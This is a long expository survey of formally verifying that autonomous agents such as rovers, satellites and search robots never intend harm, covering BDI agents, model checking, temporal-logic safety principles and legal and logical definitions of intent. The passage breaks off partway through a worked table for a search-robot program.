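# Verifying what an autonomous agent intends: methods, evidence and limits

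## What it means to verify an agent's intentions

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Verifying its intentions means proving mathematically that it will never choose an option it believes to be harmful. Computer scientists developed the method largely for robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft whose decision-making software keeps its reasons in a form that people can inspect. The method doesn't cover harm that an agent causes by accident or through ignorance, which requires other kinds of analysis.

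Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a wheeled rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, takes radiation readings at waypoints and keeps a set distance from the steel drums. If such a rover drove into a drum, its sensors might have missed the drum, so that its software had no information about an obstacle. Or the software might have had information that a drum was on the route and chosen the route anyway. A camera on the wall would record the same collision in both cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, call the decision-making software "innocent" if its information was just not accurate enough. They regard ruling out the second kind of case, a knowing choice, as the most important part of verifying an autonomous system, partly because few safeguards could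 protect people from a robot that endangered them on purpose.

### Why the machine chose as it did

Engineers build autonomous systems for places people cannot safely reach, such as deep water or a contaminated building, and for work that is too fast or tedious for a human operator. Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), distinguish these systems from automatic ones, which follow a script, and adaptive ones, which continuously adjust to their surroundings. A legged robot that takes shorter steps on ice and lifts its feet higher on sand is adaptive. It would count as autonomous if it could also leave its straight path to examine an object of interest, because its behaviour would then depend on its own goal as well as the terrain. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the boundary is often hard to draw.

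With ordinary software, engineers mostly want to know what the program does and when. With software that makes its own decisions, they also want to know why it chose one action over another. Without that answer, engineers cannot tell the rover's two collisions apart, because what happened and when are the same in both. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) break the question down into which beliefs led the agent to its choice and which intentions led to the action.

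A neural network or a complex control system can act without human intervention, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque. Fisher and colleagues therefore work with the rational agent, a decision-making component that stores explicit reasons for its choices where an engineer can look them up.

### The layers of the system and the contents of the agent

A rational agent is one part of a larger machine. Many autonomous systems have a layered structure, in which each layer has its own job and calls for its own kind of checking:

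| Layer | In an unmanned aircraft | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The aircraft, with its sensors and engines | Tests in real environments |
| Continuous control | The autopilot, which keeps the aircraft on course from moment to moment | Mathematical analysis, and tests in simulation |
| Agent | The decision-maker, which picks destinations and responds to faults | Formal verification |

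Once the agent has picked a destination, the autopilot can fly there on its own. The agent is needed again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. The agent also works with much coarser information than the autopilot does. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle's position, which a control system may store as exact coordinates, while the agent may need to know only whether the vehicle is reasonably close to where it should be. An abstraction layer between the two turns the continuous sensor data into such discrete facts.

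The predominant design for a rational agent is the BDI agent, named for beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is information the agent holds about the world, itself or other agents, and it may be incomplete or wrong. For example, the rover may believe that an obstacle lies between Waypoint A and Waypoint B. A goal, the "desire" of the name, is a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about, such as having a radiation reading from every waypoint. An intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing. If the rover has selected a plan for reaching Waypoint C, reaching Waypoint C is one of its intentions. This working definition does not separate the kinds of intent that law and philosophy distinguish. A plan is a rule the programmer supplies, specifying which steps to take in response to an event when certain beliefs hold. One of the rover's plans might be to abandon the leg to Waypoint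 B and head for Waypoint C if an obstacle appears on the way.

In an agent program, psychological terms such as "belief" and "intention" name parts of the software. Rao and Georgeff (1995) note in *BDI Agents* that the belief component can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. An engineer can therefore find out what the rover believed when it turned towards Waypoint C by reading the entry, without having to decide whether the rover has a mind.

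### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Checking whether the requirement captures what people need is a separate task, which Dennis and Fisher call validation. For example, a rover could be proved to keep half a metre from every drum even though the safe distance is a full metre.

Engineers can check a program against a requirement by testing, theorem proving or model checking. Testing is fast, but it samples only some of the program's possible runs. Theorem proving can cover them all, but it usually requires an expert and a lot of money. Dennis and colleagues (2011) prefer model checking, which explores every possible run automatically but takes a lot of computing time and memory. If the requirement fails in some run, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample, which might be one that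 a tester would not think to try. Fisher and colleagues report that failed verification attempts exposed several bugs in the controller of an orbiting satellite. One bug occurred when the satellite received a message to move somewhere new while it was already returning to its proper path. It could then end up trying to reach two places at once.

The requirements are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and mainly use two of its operators. The operator □ ("always") means that a statement holds at every moment from now on, so □¬collision means that the rover never collides with anything (¬ means "not"). The operator ◊ ("eventually") means that a statement holds at some moment from now on, so ◊at_B means that the rover reaches Waypoint B at some point.

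### The argument for checking choices

The natural safety requirement would be that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad. Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can establish this for a machine in the real world, and that engineers should prove something else.

Their argument starts from the point that engineers can keep improving their models of the real world but can never make them exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will cause. Dennis and colleagues (2018) add the practical worry that any guarantee about outcomes rests on assumptions about how the world behaves, and that in a large model these assumptions are buried so deep that the modellers may not notice them. Making the model coarser or finer does not solve the problem, since a coarse model may barely resemble the real system and a detailed one may be too complicated to analyse.

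An older approach uses a hybrid automaton, a single model of the software and its physical surroundings in which equations govern the continuous behaviour inside each discrete state. Analysts often have to treat such a model as one unit, and the technique works less well as the decision-making grows more complex. To keep the model manageable, they frequently leave out the decision-making and allow every outcome it might have produced. The check can then flag situations that the real decision-maker would have prevented.

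An agent's choices are much easier to check than their effects in the world, because the choices are discrete. An agent rarely bases a decision on the exact value of a sensor reading. It might respond when a value passes some threshold, but the control layer monitors the value and sends an alert, so the agent's decision depends only on whether the alert has arrived. A model checker can check every choice because there are finitely many, whereas their effects are typically infinite.

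Verification must also account for percepts, the pieces of information that reach the agent from its sensors or environment. Engineers first go through the agent's program to find every percept it can receive. The model checker then tries all possible combinations of them. There can be very many combinations, but the result holds whatever percepts the agent receives, and engineers don't have to predict how the world will behave.

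Fisher and colleagues conclude that engineers should verify the choices and not the outcomes. What they can prove is that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. In the notation of Dennis and colleagues (2018), the requirement changes from

□¬bad

to

□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". For the rover, "it never hits a drum" becomes "at every moment, it believes that it is not hitting a drum". Requirements about good outcomes change in the same way, from ◊good to ◊B good. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the new safety formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker than what they wrote. An agent with no belief about the matter either way satisfies the paraphrase but fails the formula.

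Neither version covers what the agent is trying to do. Fisher and colleagues add a rule that the agent must never intend to achieve something it believes will eventually lead to a bad situation. The rover that hit the drum because its sensors missed it followed this rule, but the rover that knew about the drum and drove on broke it.

Uncertainty about the world rules out unconditional guarantees about outcomes but not conditional ones, which Fisher and colleagues use themselves. One of their examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors. Checking the agent alone shows that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If engineers add the assumptions that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work, they can prove the stronger result that either the robot will find the person or the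 area really is empty. The approach moves these assumptions out of the model and states them explicitly, so engineers can test them separately. They need to do this because an agent with wrong beliefs can pass every check on its choices and still cause harm.

### The comparison with a pilot

Fisher and colleagues also want to judge the agent, to some extent, as people judge one another, and this reason would hold even if the world were easy to model. In their view, a person behaves safely by considering all the available information and competently making the safest decision they believe possible. If a survivor lies under rubble where no sensor can reach, a search robot that leaves has still made the best decision it could with the information it had.

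The comparison has a practical use in certification, the process of convincing a legal authority that a system's makers have explored and dealt with the relevant safety requirements. When engineers argue that an aircraft should be certified, they usually assume that the pilot, given the right information and capabilities, will act to keep it safe. They rarely analyze the pilot's motives further and take them to be good. Fisher and colleagues point out that if an agent replaces the pilot, engineers no longer have to assume this, because they can examine the agent's intentions and choices in detail.

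Only agents whose reasons are written in their programs offer this advantage. If an opaque neural network commanded the aircraft, an analyst could verify its intentions no better than a human pilot's, and perhaps less well. Regulators also expect more of a pilot than good intentions. Unmanned aircraft have to be equivalent to manned ones, and Fisher and colleagues concede that human equivalence is difficult to specify. They started with a very small part of the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn to the right.

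Nuclear regulators have a similar interest. Representatives of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation had earlier helped to write principles for robots in hazardous places, including that autonomous components should be as transparent and verifiable as possible. In the rover example, Luckcuck and colleagues imagine an inspector who wants to know that the agent will not choose to break a safety rule, much as one would expect of a human worker. The inspector asks why the rover cannot go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The system runs the instruction through the agent's reasoning without moving the rover, finds that the plan cannot proceed, and reports which rule blocks it. In 2022 this was only a design, with implementation left to future work. Such a dry run also tests only one instruction at a time, so for full coverage Luckcuck and colleagues turn to model checking of the agent's program.

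### From philosophy to model checkers

The idea of intention behind this work comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans that organise a person's activities over time, and distinguished the effects a person intends from those the person merely expects. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, applied this idea to machines. They sketched an architecture in which an agent with limited computing time uses the plans it has already adopted to narrow down what it still has to think about. Rao and Georgeff connected the theory with working software, and by 1995 their air-traffic management system, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport. Rao also devised AgentSpeak, a programming language for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents from which most later ones descend.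 Model checking of AgentSpeak programs dates from 2003, and Bordini surveyed that work in a talk called *Verifying Autonomous Agents*. The early tools, which Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, translated a restricted, finite version of the language into a form that existing model checkers could accept. Each further agent language would have needed its own translation, so Dennis and colleagues (2011) built a common layer that could support many BDI languages, together with a model checker, AJPF, that has direct access to an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They called it the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs, but acknowledged that it was relatively slow. The 2023 textbook by Dennis and Fisher brings this work together, with case studies on satellites, unmanned aircraft and ethical decision-making.

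## Deciding what counts as intending harm

Before engineers can prove that an agent never intends harm, they have to decide which relations between an agent and a harm count as intent. Someone who causes harm may have wanted it, needed it for something else, expected it, overlooked it, or been unable to foresee it. The table applies these five relations to the rover in the drum store and gives the category that criminal law would typically use if a person had done the same.

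| Relation to the harm | What the rover does | Legal category for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at as an end | It has the goal of puncturing a drum | Direct intent |
| Aimed at as a means | It knocks a drum over to clear its route | Direct intent |
| Foreseen as a side effect | It takes a narrow passage, believing that it will scrape a drum open | Oblique intent if the harm is practically certain, recklessness if it is an unjustified risk |
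| Negligently unforeseen | It hits a drum that a competent system would have detected | Negligence |
| Unforeseeable | It keeps its distance, but a drum with hidden corrosion gives way as it passes | None, except where the law requires only proof of harm |

The legal categories are useful because courts have spent a long time on cases near the borders between them, although the terms vary between countries and a rover cannot commit a crime.

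### Direct and oblique intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases definitions of intent for machines on criminal law rather than on psychology or ethics. Ashton argues that a definition based on precedent better protects programmers if their machine's conduct comes before a court.

A person directly intends a result that they aim at. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have adapted, calls such a result the person's "conscious object". A person can aim at a result without liking it, as when a patient has a tooth pulled to prevent toothache later. People also directly intend the means they use to achieve their aims. In 1960 an English court found that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that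 a hit is improbable still intends to kill, since otherwise people could attempt such shots with impunity.

Oblique intent covers side effects. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not aim to kill the passengers but knows that they are practically certain to die if the bomb explodes. In such murder cases, judges in England and Wales follow *R v Woollin* and direct jurors that they may infer intent only if death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty" and the defendant realised this.

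Read literally, the direction lets off a bomber with a bad bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are far from certain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, therefore proposed asking what the defendant knew would happen if the plan succeeded. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, puts both versions into one definition. Suppose that an agent takes action a in order to bring about y. It obliquely intends a side effect x if, by its own estimate, either

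P(x | a) > C or P(x | a, y) > C

where C is the threshold for practical certainty. With the unreliable bomb, the probability of death given the action is 0.015, but the probability of death given the action and a successful explosion is 1, so the bomber obliquely intends the deaths. Ashton doesn't fix a value for C. A low value would turn many ordinary risks into intended harms.

Recklessness falls below that threshold. The Model Penal Code defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. No single percentage can define such a risk, because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Risk also accumulates with repetition, so a machine that takes an independent 0.5% risk a thousand times has a more than 99% chance of causing the harm at least once. Ashton concludes that stopping an algorithm from being reckless is in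 many ways harder than stopping it from intending harm, because the programmer needs an outside standard of acceptable risk and a ranking of harms by severity.

Both kinds of intent depend on what the actor foresaw, while negligence depends on what the actor should have foreseen. English law blurred this distinction after a 1961 case, *DPP v Smith*, in which the court treated the natural consequences of an act as intended. The test did not last long because it narrowed the gap between murder and manslaughter too much. Jurors must infer what a person foresaw from words and conduct, but Ashton points out that an investigator may be able to look up an algorithm's estimate of the consequences. That works well for an agent that stores its beliefs, but much less well for a learned system that picks actions without explicitly predicting their results.

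### What a definition for algorithms needs

Ashton lists twelve requirements for a usable definition. The agent must be at least potentially aware of the result and must foresee that its action can cause it, judged by the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The agent must also have alternatives, it must actually do something, and its action must be a cause of the result. An intention about the future requires a commitment to act. An agent can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens, because intent depends on the agent's state when it acted. Finally, the definition must count necessary means as directly intended and practically certain side effects as obliquely intended.

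Ashton derives a definition of direct intent from these requirements, with four conditions: the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. Ashton offers two ways to meet the last condition. Either the agent has the result as its aim, or some other available action would have been less likely to produce it. Ashton defends the second alternative as reflecting what courts do when they cannot directly observe a defendant's aims, such as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person. Taken literally, though, it makes every foreseen and avoidable side effect directly intended. A driver who foresees a small risk of a crash could have stayed at home, and so would directly intend the crash. The definition works better without this alternative when the agent's aims can be read directly.

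An agent program with fixed plans meets the commitment requirement from the start, because it is committed in advance to what it will do in each situation. By Ashton's definition of ulterior intent (the intention to do something later), such a program already intends a harm if it can foresee a situation, however unlikely, in which it would intentionally cause that harm. Ashton notes that under English law on criminal attempts, the machine might count as committing a crime as soon as someone switched it on. Engineers don't need to settle that legal question, but the definition suits model checking, which can find such situations before anyone deploys the program.

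### Three test cases

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples from philosophy and computer science that any account of intention should get right. Three of them test the distinctions between the five relations.

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. The payout is his end and the fire is his means, so he directly intends both. The destruction of the car is a side effect. Ward and colleagues, who define only direct intent, test whether an agent intends an outcome by supposing that it would happen even if the agent acted differently. They then ask whether the agent would still have any reason to act as it did. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire,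 so he does not directly intend its destruction. He obliquely intends it if he regards it as practically certain. Engineers who rule out only direct intent would therefore prohibit the damage to the garage but not the damage to the car.

A robot surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour who will probably die in the operation but would certainly die without it. The patient dies. Under Ashton's definition, the robot did not obliquely intend the death, because it was trying to save the patient and an agent cannot obliquely intend the opposite of its aim. This holds even though the surgery caused the death and the robot expected death as the most likely result, and even if death was probable enough to pass the test P(x | a) > C. The death was not a side effect either, because side effects accompany a plan's success, and here the plan failed. The robot was also not reckless if the risk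 was justified, which it plausibly was when the alternative was certain death. Whether an agent may cause one harm to prevent another is a separate question.

In the third case, Louis plans to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis intended his uncle's death and caused it, but he didn't intend to cause it in this way. When the accident happened, he didn't know who the pedestrian was and wasn't trying to hit anyone. The death was negligently unforeseen if a careful driver would have pulled over, and otherwise unforeseeable. An investigator who checked only that Louis had the intention and that the uncle died would wrongly conclude that he killed his uncle intentionally. A check on Louis's intentions would still have caught him, because he was planning the murder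 when he got into the car.

### Intention as commitment

Legal definitions rely on the notion of an aim without defining it. Bratman's theory of intention gives a way to recognise an aim by its role in a person's thinking. Someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. The intention rules out conflicting intentions, so someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow can't also intend to fly to Shenzhen tomorrow. The person also keeps track of whether they are succeeding, and tries again if they are not.

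An expected side effect plays none of these roles. A patient who expects a filling to hurt doesn't look for ways to make it hurt, may plan to take a painkiller, and won't ask the dentist to start again if it doesn't hurt.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's three roles into a formal logic that builds intention from beliefs and goals. An intention is a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer holds. An agent that intends to bring about some state also needs at least the beginnings of a plan. As Ashton explains in a summary of the theory, the state must also not come about in a way that was never part of the agent's goals. This last condition excludes accidents like the one that killed Louis's uncle.

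Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention the same standing as belief and goal. This let them describe agents that differ in how firmly they keep their intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up when it no longer has the corresponding goal. If the rover were blindly committed to reaching Waypoint C, it would keep trying even after it came to believe that the only route had collapsed.

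Their logic uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Each world is a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world that, as far as the agent can tell, might be the real one. The agent has the statement as a goal if it is true in all of the agent's goal worlds, and intends it if it is true in all of the agent's intention worlds. Every belief world must contain a goal world, which keeps only the branches the agent wants, and every goal world must contain an intention world, which keeps only the branches the agent has committed to. This ensures that an agent never intends what it believes to be impossible.

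### The side-effect problem

A patient may intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that fillings always hurt, without intending to be in pain. Many simple logics of intention wrongly imply that the patient also intends the pain. Logicians call this the side-effect problem.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a single line of events, and an agent's goal worlds are all among its belief worlds. Anything the agent believes to be inevitable is therefore true in all its goal worlds and becomes one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff object that an agent would have the sunrise as a goal just because it expects the sun to rise. The patient also has the pain as a goal, but does not intend it because the goal is not persistent: if the patient learns of an anaesthetic, the pain stops being a goal without anyone having achieved it or found it impossible. This explanation works only if the patient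 might stop believing that fillings hurt. Rao and Georgeff insist that someone who will always believe that fillings hurt should not have to intend the pain either.

They achieve this by making their rule about worlds run in one direction only. Every belief world needs a goal world inside it, but there can be further goal and intention worlds that lie inside no belief world. One of the patient's intention worlds can therefore contain a filling without pain, although the patient believes that no such world is real. Pain is then not true in all the intention worlds, so the patient does not intend it. Leaving out the operators for branching time, and writing I for "the agent intends", Rao and Georgeff prove that the following three statements can be true together:

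I filling, B□(filling ⇒ pain), ¬I pain

The proof shows only that the logic permits this combination. It doesn't determine which expected effects an agent intends, and an agent that wants the pain is equally consistent with the logic. The solution is also incomplete because Rao and Georgeff keep the standard rule that an agent intends every logical consequence of what it intends. Under this rule, the patient who intends to have a tooth filled also intends that either the tooth is filled or the clinic burns down. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this as a familiar defect of possible-worlds logics.

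Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that even a much weaker rule is too strong. Under this rule, an agent who intends one statement to be true must also intend any statement she knows is equivalent to it, meaning that neither can be true without the other. In their counterexample, a citizen intends to pay her taxes. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes go on ceremonies" are true in exactly the same circumstances. She still doesn't intend to fund the ceremonies, and ignorance can't explain this because she knows the statements are equivalent. Khaitovich and Özgün attribute it to control, since she can decide whether to pay but not what the monarch does with the money.

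Possible worlds alone can't separate the two statements, because both are true in the same worlds. A logic that can treat such statements differently is called hyperintensional. In Khaitovich and Özgün's version, an agent intends a statement if two conditions hold. The statement must be true in every world where the agent's intentions are fulfilled, and making it true must be at least part of a solution to the agent's decision problem. An agent therefore intends a known consequence of its intentions only when that consequence also bears on its problem.

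An earlier proposal by Beddor and Goldstein also tied intentions to decision problems, but it represented a problem by dividing up the possible worlds among its solutions. Khaitovich and Özgün use the example of a ticket clerk to show that this is still too coarse. A customer asks for a train ticket by service number. The clerk knows that the number belongs to the 13:00 train from platform 2, but is only trying to find the right ticket in a pile of 48. Any division of the worlds by service number also settles the platform and the time, so the earlier proposal implies that the clerk intends those as well. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat each decision problem as a basic object and list separately which statements help to solve it. They also give a complete set of axioms for the resulting logic.

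However, whoever builds the model has to supply the list. If an engineer left damage to drums out of the rover's decision problem, the rover could never intend such damage, whatever it knew or did. The logic may describe human intention well, but it would make a poor safety test on its own. Khaitovich and Özgün also leave combining intention with belief for later work. Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, combines belief, preference, intention and time, and provides a model-checking algorithm. But Cao's logic has an axiom under which an agent that intends one statement intends every statement it believes to be equivalent, so the taxpayer does intend to fund the ceremonies.

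### The 2013 safety principle

All these logics allow an agent to foresee a harm, act anyway, and not intend the harm. That is reasonable as an account of the dentist's patient, but it leaves a gap in any safety requirement that mentions only intended harm. The rule proposed in *Verifying autonomous systems*, that an agent must never intend something it believes will lead to a bad situation, closes much of this gap. Its formula is

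B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

where φ stands for anything the agent might intend. None of the properties that Fisher and colleagues report checking in the article has this form, and the formula differs from their explanation of it in three ways.

The first difference concerns time. Logicians normally evaluate a temporal formula at the start of a run. Evaluated then, the formula covers only what the agent believes at the start, and makes the resulting bans permanent. If the rover initially believed that a drum blocked the way to Waypoint C, it could never intend to go there, even after workers had removed the drum and it had updated its beliefs. If it discovered a drum halfway through the run, the formula would not apply.

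The arrow inside the belief causes another problem. In standard logic, "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. An agent usually intends things that are not yet true, and Cao's logic even makes this a condition of intending them. An agent that believes φ to be false now, and reasons logically, also believes φ ⇒ ◊bad, so the formula would forbid nearly every useful intention. The explanation in the article is clearly about what achieving φ would lead to. A formula closer to it is

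□(B□(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ)

This version applies throughout the run and concerns every future moment at which φ might come true.

Both formulas also cover only the period from when the agent achieves φ onwards. If the rover strikes a drum on its way to Waypoint C, the collision is over before that period begins. Engineers can deal with this by choosing a "bad" condition that stays true once it becomes true, such as "a drum has been damaged".

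With these corrections, the principle is strictly stronger than □¬I harm, the requirement that the agent never intends harm. The principle implies this requirement because φ can be the harm itself. Harm that is happening now happens now or later, so "harm ⇒ ◊harm" is always true, and the principle forbids an agent that believes such logical truths to intend harm. The requirement does not imply the principle. Bob never intends to destroy Alice's car, so he satisfies □¬I harm if the car's destruction is the only harm in question, but the principle forbids him to burn the garage because he believes that the fire will destroy the car.

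The two requirements also differ on means, because the steps of a plan can be plain actions as well as further goals. If the programmer wrote "knock the drum over" as an action, the program's data would never contain an intention to damage the drum, even though the damage was a means in Ashton's sense.

| How the harm comes about | □¬I harm | The 2013 principle, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| It is a goal the agent is pursuing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
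| It results from a plain action that the agent uses as a means | Allowed | Forbidden if the agent believes that achieving its goal involves the harm |
| The agent believes it will be a side effect of success | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The agent believes it is only probable | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent has no belief about it | Allowed | Allowed |
| It results from the agent's failure to act | Allowed | Allowed |

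Dennis and colleagues replaced □¬bad with the requirement □B¬bad, which concerns only what the agent believes about the present. A rover that bumps into a drum by accident and notices has violated □B¬bad but not the 2013 principle. A rover on its way to ram a drum already violates the principle, but it can satisfy □B¬bad until the collision.

The principle covers known side effects, so it comes close to banning oblique intent as well as direct intent. It also handles the unreliable bomb correctly, because it refers to what the agent believes will happen if it achieves its goal, however unlikely success is. But unlike the law, it makes no exception for justified harm. If pain counts as bad, a robot dentist that expects its fillings to hurt is forbidden to intend to fill a tooth. To allow fillings, the engineer has to take pain off the list of bad things, and then the principle no longer protects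 against needless pain. Fisher and colleagues recognise that bad situations differ in seriousness but leave this to future work.

The principle does not cover omissions, since it restricts only what the agent intends. A rover that notices a leaking drum and does nothing still complies with it. Criminal law has a similar default. Ashton notes that a failure to act can be enough for some crimes, but only in restricted circumstances, typically when the person had a duty of care towards the victim. An engineer who wants the rover to report leaks has to add that duty as a separate requirement. Fisher and colleagues similarly required their satellite to form an intention to return to its path whenever it believes it has left it.

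Ignorance is a more awkward gap, because an agent passes more easily the fewer links between actions and harms its beliefs contain. This favors bad design, since an agent with no beliefs about damage would always pass. Courts have sometimes treated people who deliberately avoided knowing something as if they had known it. Ashton thinks an algorithm could conceivably come to misjudge likelihoods in a way that keeps it from intending crimes. Whether an agent knows enough is a question about negligence, and an engineer can answer it only by comparing the agent's beliefs with an outside standard of what such a machine ought to know.

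The principle does not cover harm that is merely probable, because under it the agent either believes that its goal leads to something bad or does not. Suppose the rover tries to squeeze between two drums, believing that it has a one in ten chance of getting through and will puncture a drum if it fails. Success would cause no harm, so the principle allows the attempt. But the damage is 90% likely, so Ashton's definition would count it as obliquely intended at any threshold below that, unless avoiding the damage was part of the rover's aim. Fisher and colleagues suggest a future version in which the agent never chooses a course of action that it believes is more likely than its other options to lead to a bad situation. This is almost the same comparison that made Ashton's definition of direct intent too broad, and it has the same drawback. Ashton warns that an autonomous car that always minimised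 the chance of a bad outcome might never leave the garage.

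## Building an agent whose reasons can be inspected

Checking an agent's intentions is useful only if the agent stores its intentions and acts on them. Engineers try to ensure both by keeping the important decisions in the agent layer and writing the abstraction layer as separate code, so a reviewer can see how sensor data become beliefs.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, suggests choosing the technique for each component much as one would choose a person for the same job, by asking how anyone could check its decisions and how far to trust those checks. Neural networks and other learned components suit tasks that are hard to describe in rules, such as recognising objects in a camera image. Luckcuck would leave the high-level decisions to a symbolic program, which consists of explicit statements and rules that engineers can inspect, though someone has to write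 all the rules.

### From sensor readings to beliefs

Dennis and colleagues built a control system for satellites that fly in formation. The system has four components, which they call engines. The physical engine controls the thrusters from moment to moment. The continuous engine does calculations, such as working out a path to a new position. The reasoning engine is the agent, and an abstraction engine connects it to the other two.

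Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster can draw on either of two fuel lines. If a line ruptures, its pressure drops. The control components work with readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the agent only needs to know whether the thruster is broken. The abstraction engine turns a low reading into the belief `broken(x)`, where x names the thruster, and does not add that belief if the pressure is normal. It also translates the agent's commands for the control components, so the agent can order a change of fuel line without knowing how the valves work.

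This arrangement lets the programmer describe the few facts that matter to each decision instead of specifying what the satellite should do in every possible configuration. It also gives engineers a complete list of what the agent can find out. Dennis and colleagues read the abstraction engine's code and found that it could pass on only four kinds of belief: that the satellite is close to some position, that a thruster is broken, that a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and that a path to some position is available. Nothing else about the satellite's condition can affect the agent's choices, although messages from other agents can.

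The abstraction engine's programmer also makes a safety decision by setting the pressure at which a thruster counts as broken. If that threshold is too low, the agent will keep using a leaking line, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's program will miss the error.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

Dennis and colleagues wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language designed with verification in mind. Every Gwendolen plan has the form

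trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists what must be true of the agent's beliefs and goals before it can use the plan, and the body lists the steps to take. For example, the robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors has this plan:

`+!leave : {B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y)} ← +found`

The trigger `+!leave` means the robot has taken on the goal of being able to leave. The guard requires the robot to believe that it and a human are at the same square. The capital letters are variables, which the interpreter (the software that runs the program) fills in from the robot's beliefs. The body adds the belief `found`. A minus sign would remove a belief. A step without a sign, such as `move_to(0,1)`, is an action that another component carries out, in this case the motors.

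Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, defines exactly how the interpreter runs such a program. It repeats the following cycle:

1. It collects new percepts, and creates a small intention for each belief that it needs to add or remove as a result.
2. It turns each waiting message into another small intention.
3. It selects one intention to work on. By default this is the most recent one that is not waiting for something.
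4. If the first item in that intention is a goal or event without any steps yet, it looks for plans whose trigger and guard match. By default it uses the first one in the program.
5. It executes one step and starts again.

The order of the plans matters because of the default in stage 4. A later paper by Dennis, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems* like the 2013 article, describes a vehicle with one plan for stopping at obstacles and another for following paths. If the vehicle detects an obstacle and a path at once, both plans apply, and if they are in the wrong order, it follows the path into the obstacle.

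If no plan matches a goal, the agent keeps the goal and may find a plan for it later. If no plan matches a change of belief, the interpreter ignores the event. It also ignores messages that match no plan, and their content may be lost. An agent can therefore learn about a danger and do nothing because its programmer wrote no plan for it.

### What an intention is in the machine

In Gwendolen, an intention is a stack of steps, each stored with the event that prompted it. Dennis gives the example of a robot whose goal is to clean a room. Its intention starts with two steps, going to the room and vacuuming it, both linked to the goal of cleaning. When the robot commits to going to the room, the interpreter adds three steps to the top of the stack: plan a route, follow it, and enter the room. These are linked to the goal of reaching the room. A reviewer who wants to know why the robot is driving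 down a corridor can read down the stack and see that it is following a route to reach the room, and that it is going to the room to clean it.

In Gwendolen, "intention" has a broader meaning than the working definition of a goal for which the agent has selected a plan, because even a new percept creates an intention. The model checker AJPF uses the narrower definition when it evaluates a requirement, so it doesn't count such bookkeeping entries as things the agent intends.

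### The search robot, step by step

The search robot has to examine the squares of a grid until it has found the survivor or ruled out every square. Its sensors detect a human only in the square it occupies. Besides a map of the grid, it has five plans for the goal `leave`:

| What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It has no position yet, and some square is unchecked | Records that square as its position and moves there |
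| It is at a square with no human, and another square is unchecked | Marks its square as empty, records the other square as its position and moves there |
| It is at a square with no human, and no other square is unchecked | Marks its square as empty and deletes its position |
| It is at a square with a human | Records that it has found someone |
| The whole area is empty | Records that it can leave |

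Suppose the grid is 3 × 3, with squares numbered from (0,0) to (2,2), and the survivor is at (0,1). The table below shows how the program runs under Dennis's rules, leaving out the robot's map and the belief changes for which the robot has no plan.

| Step just executed | Beliefs | Goal | Contents of the intentions, next step first |
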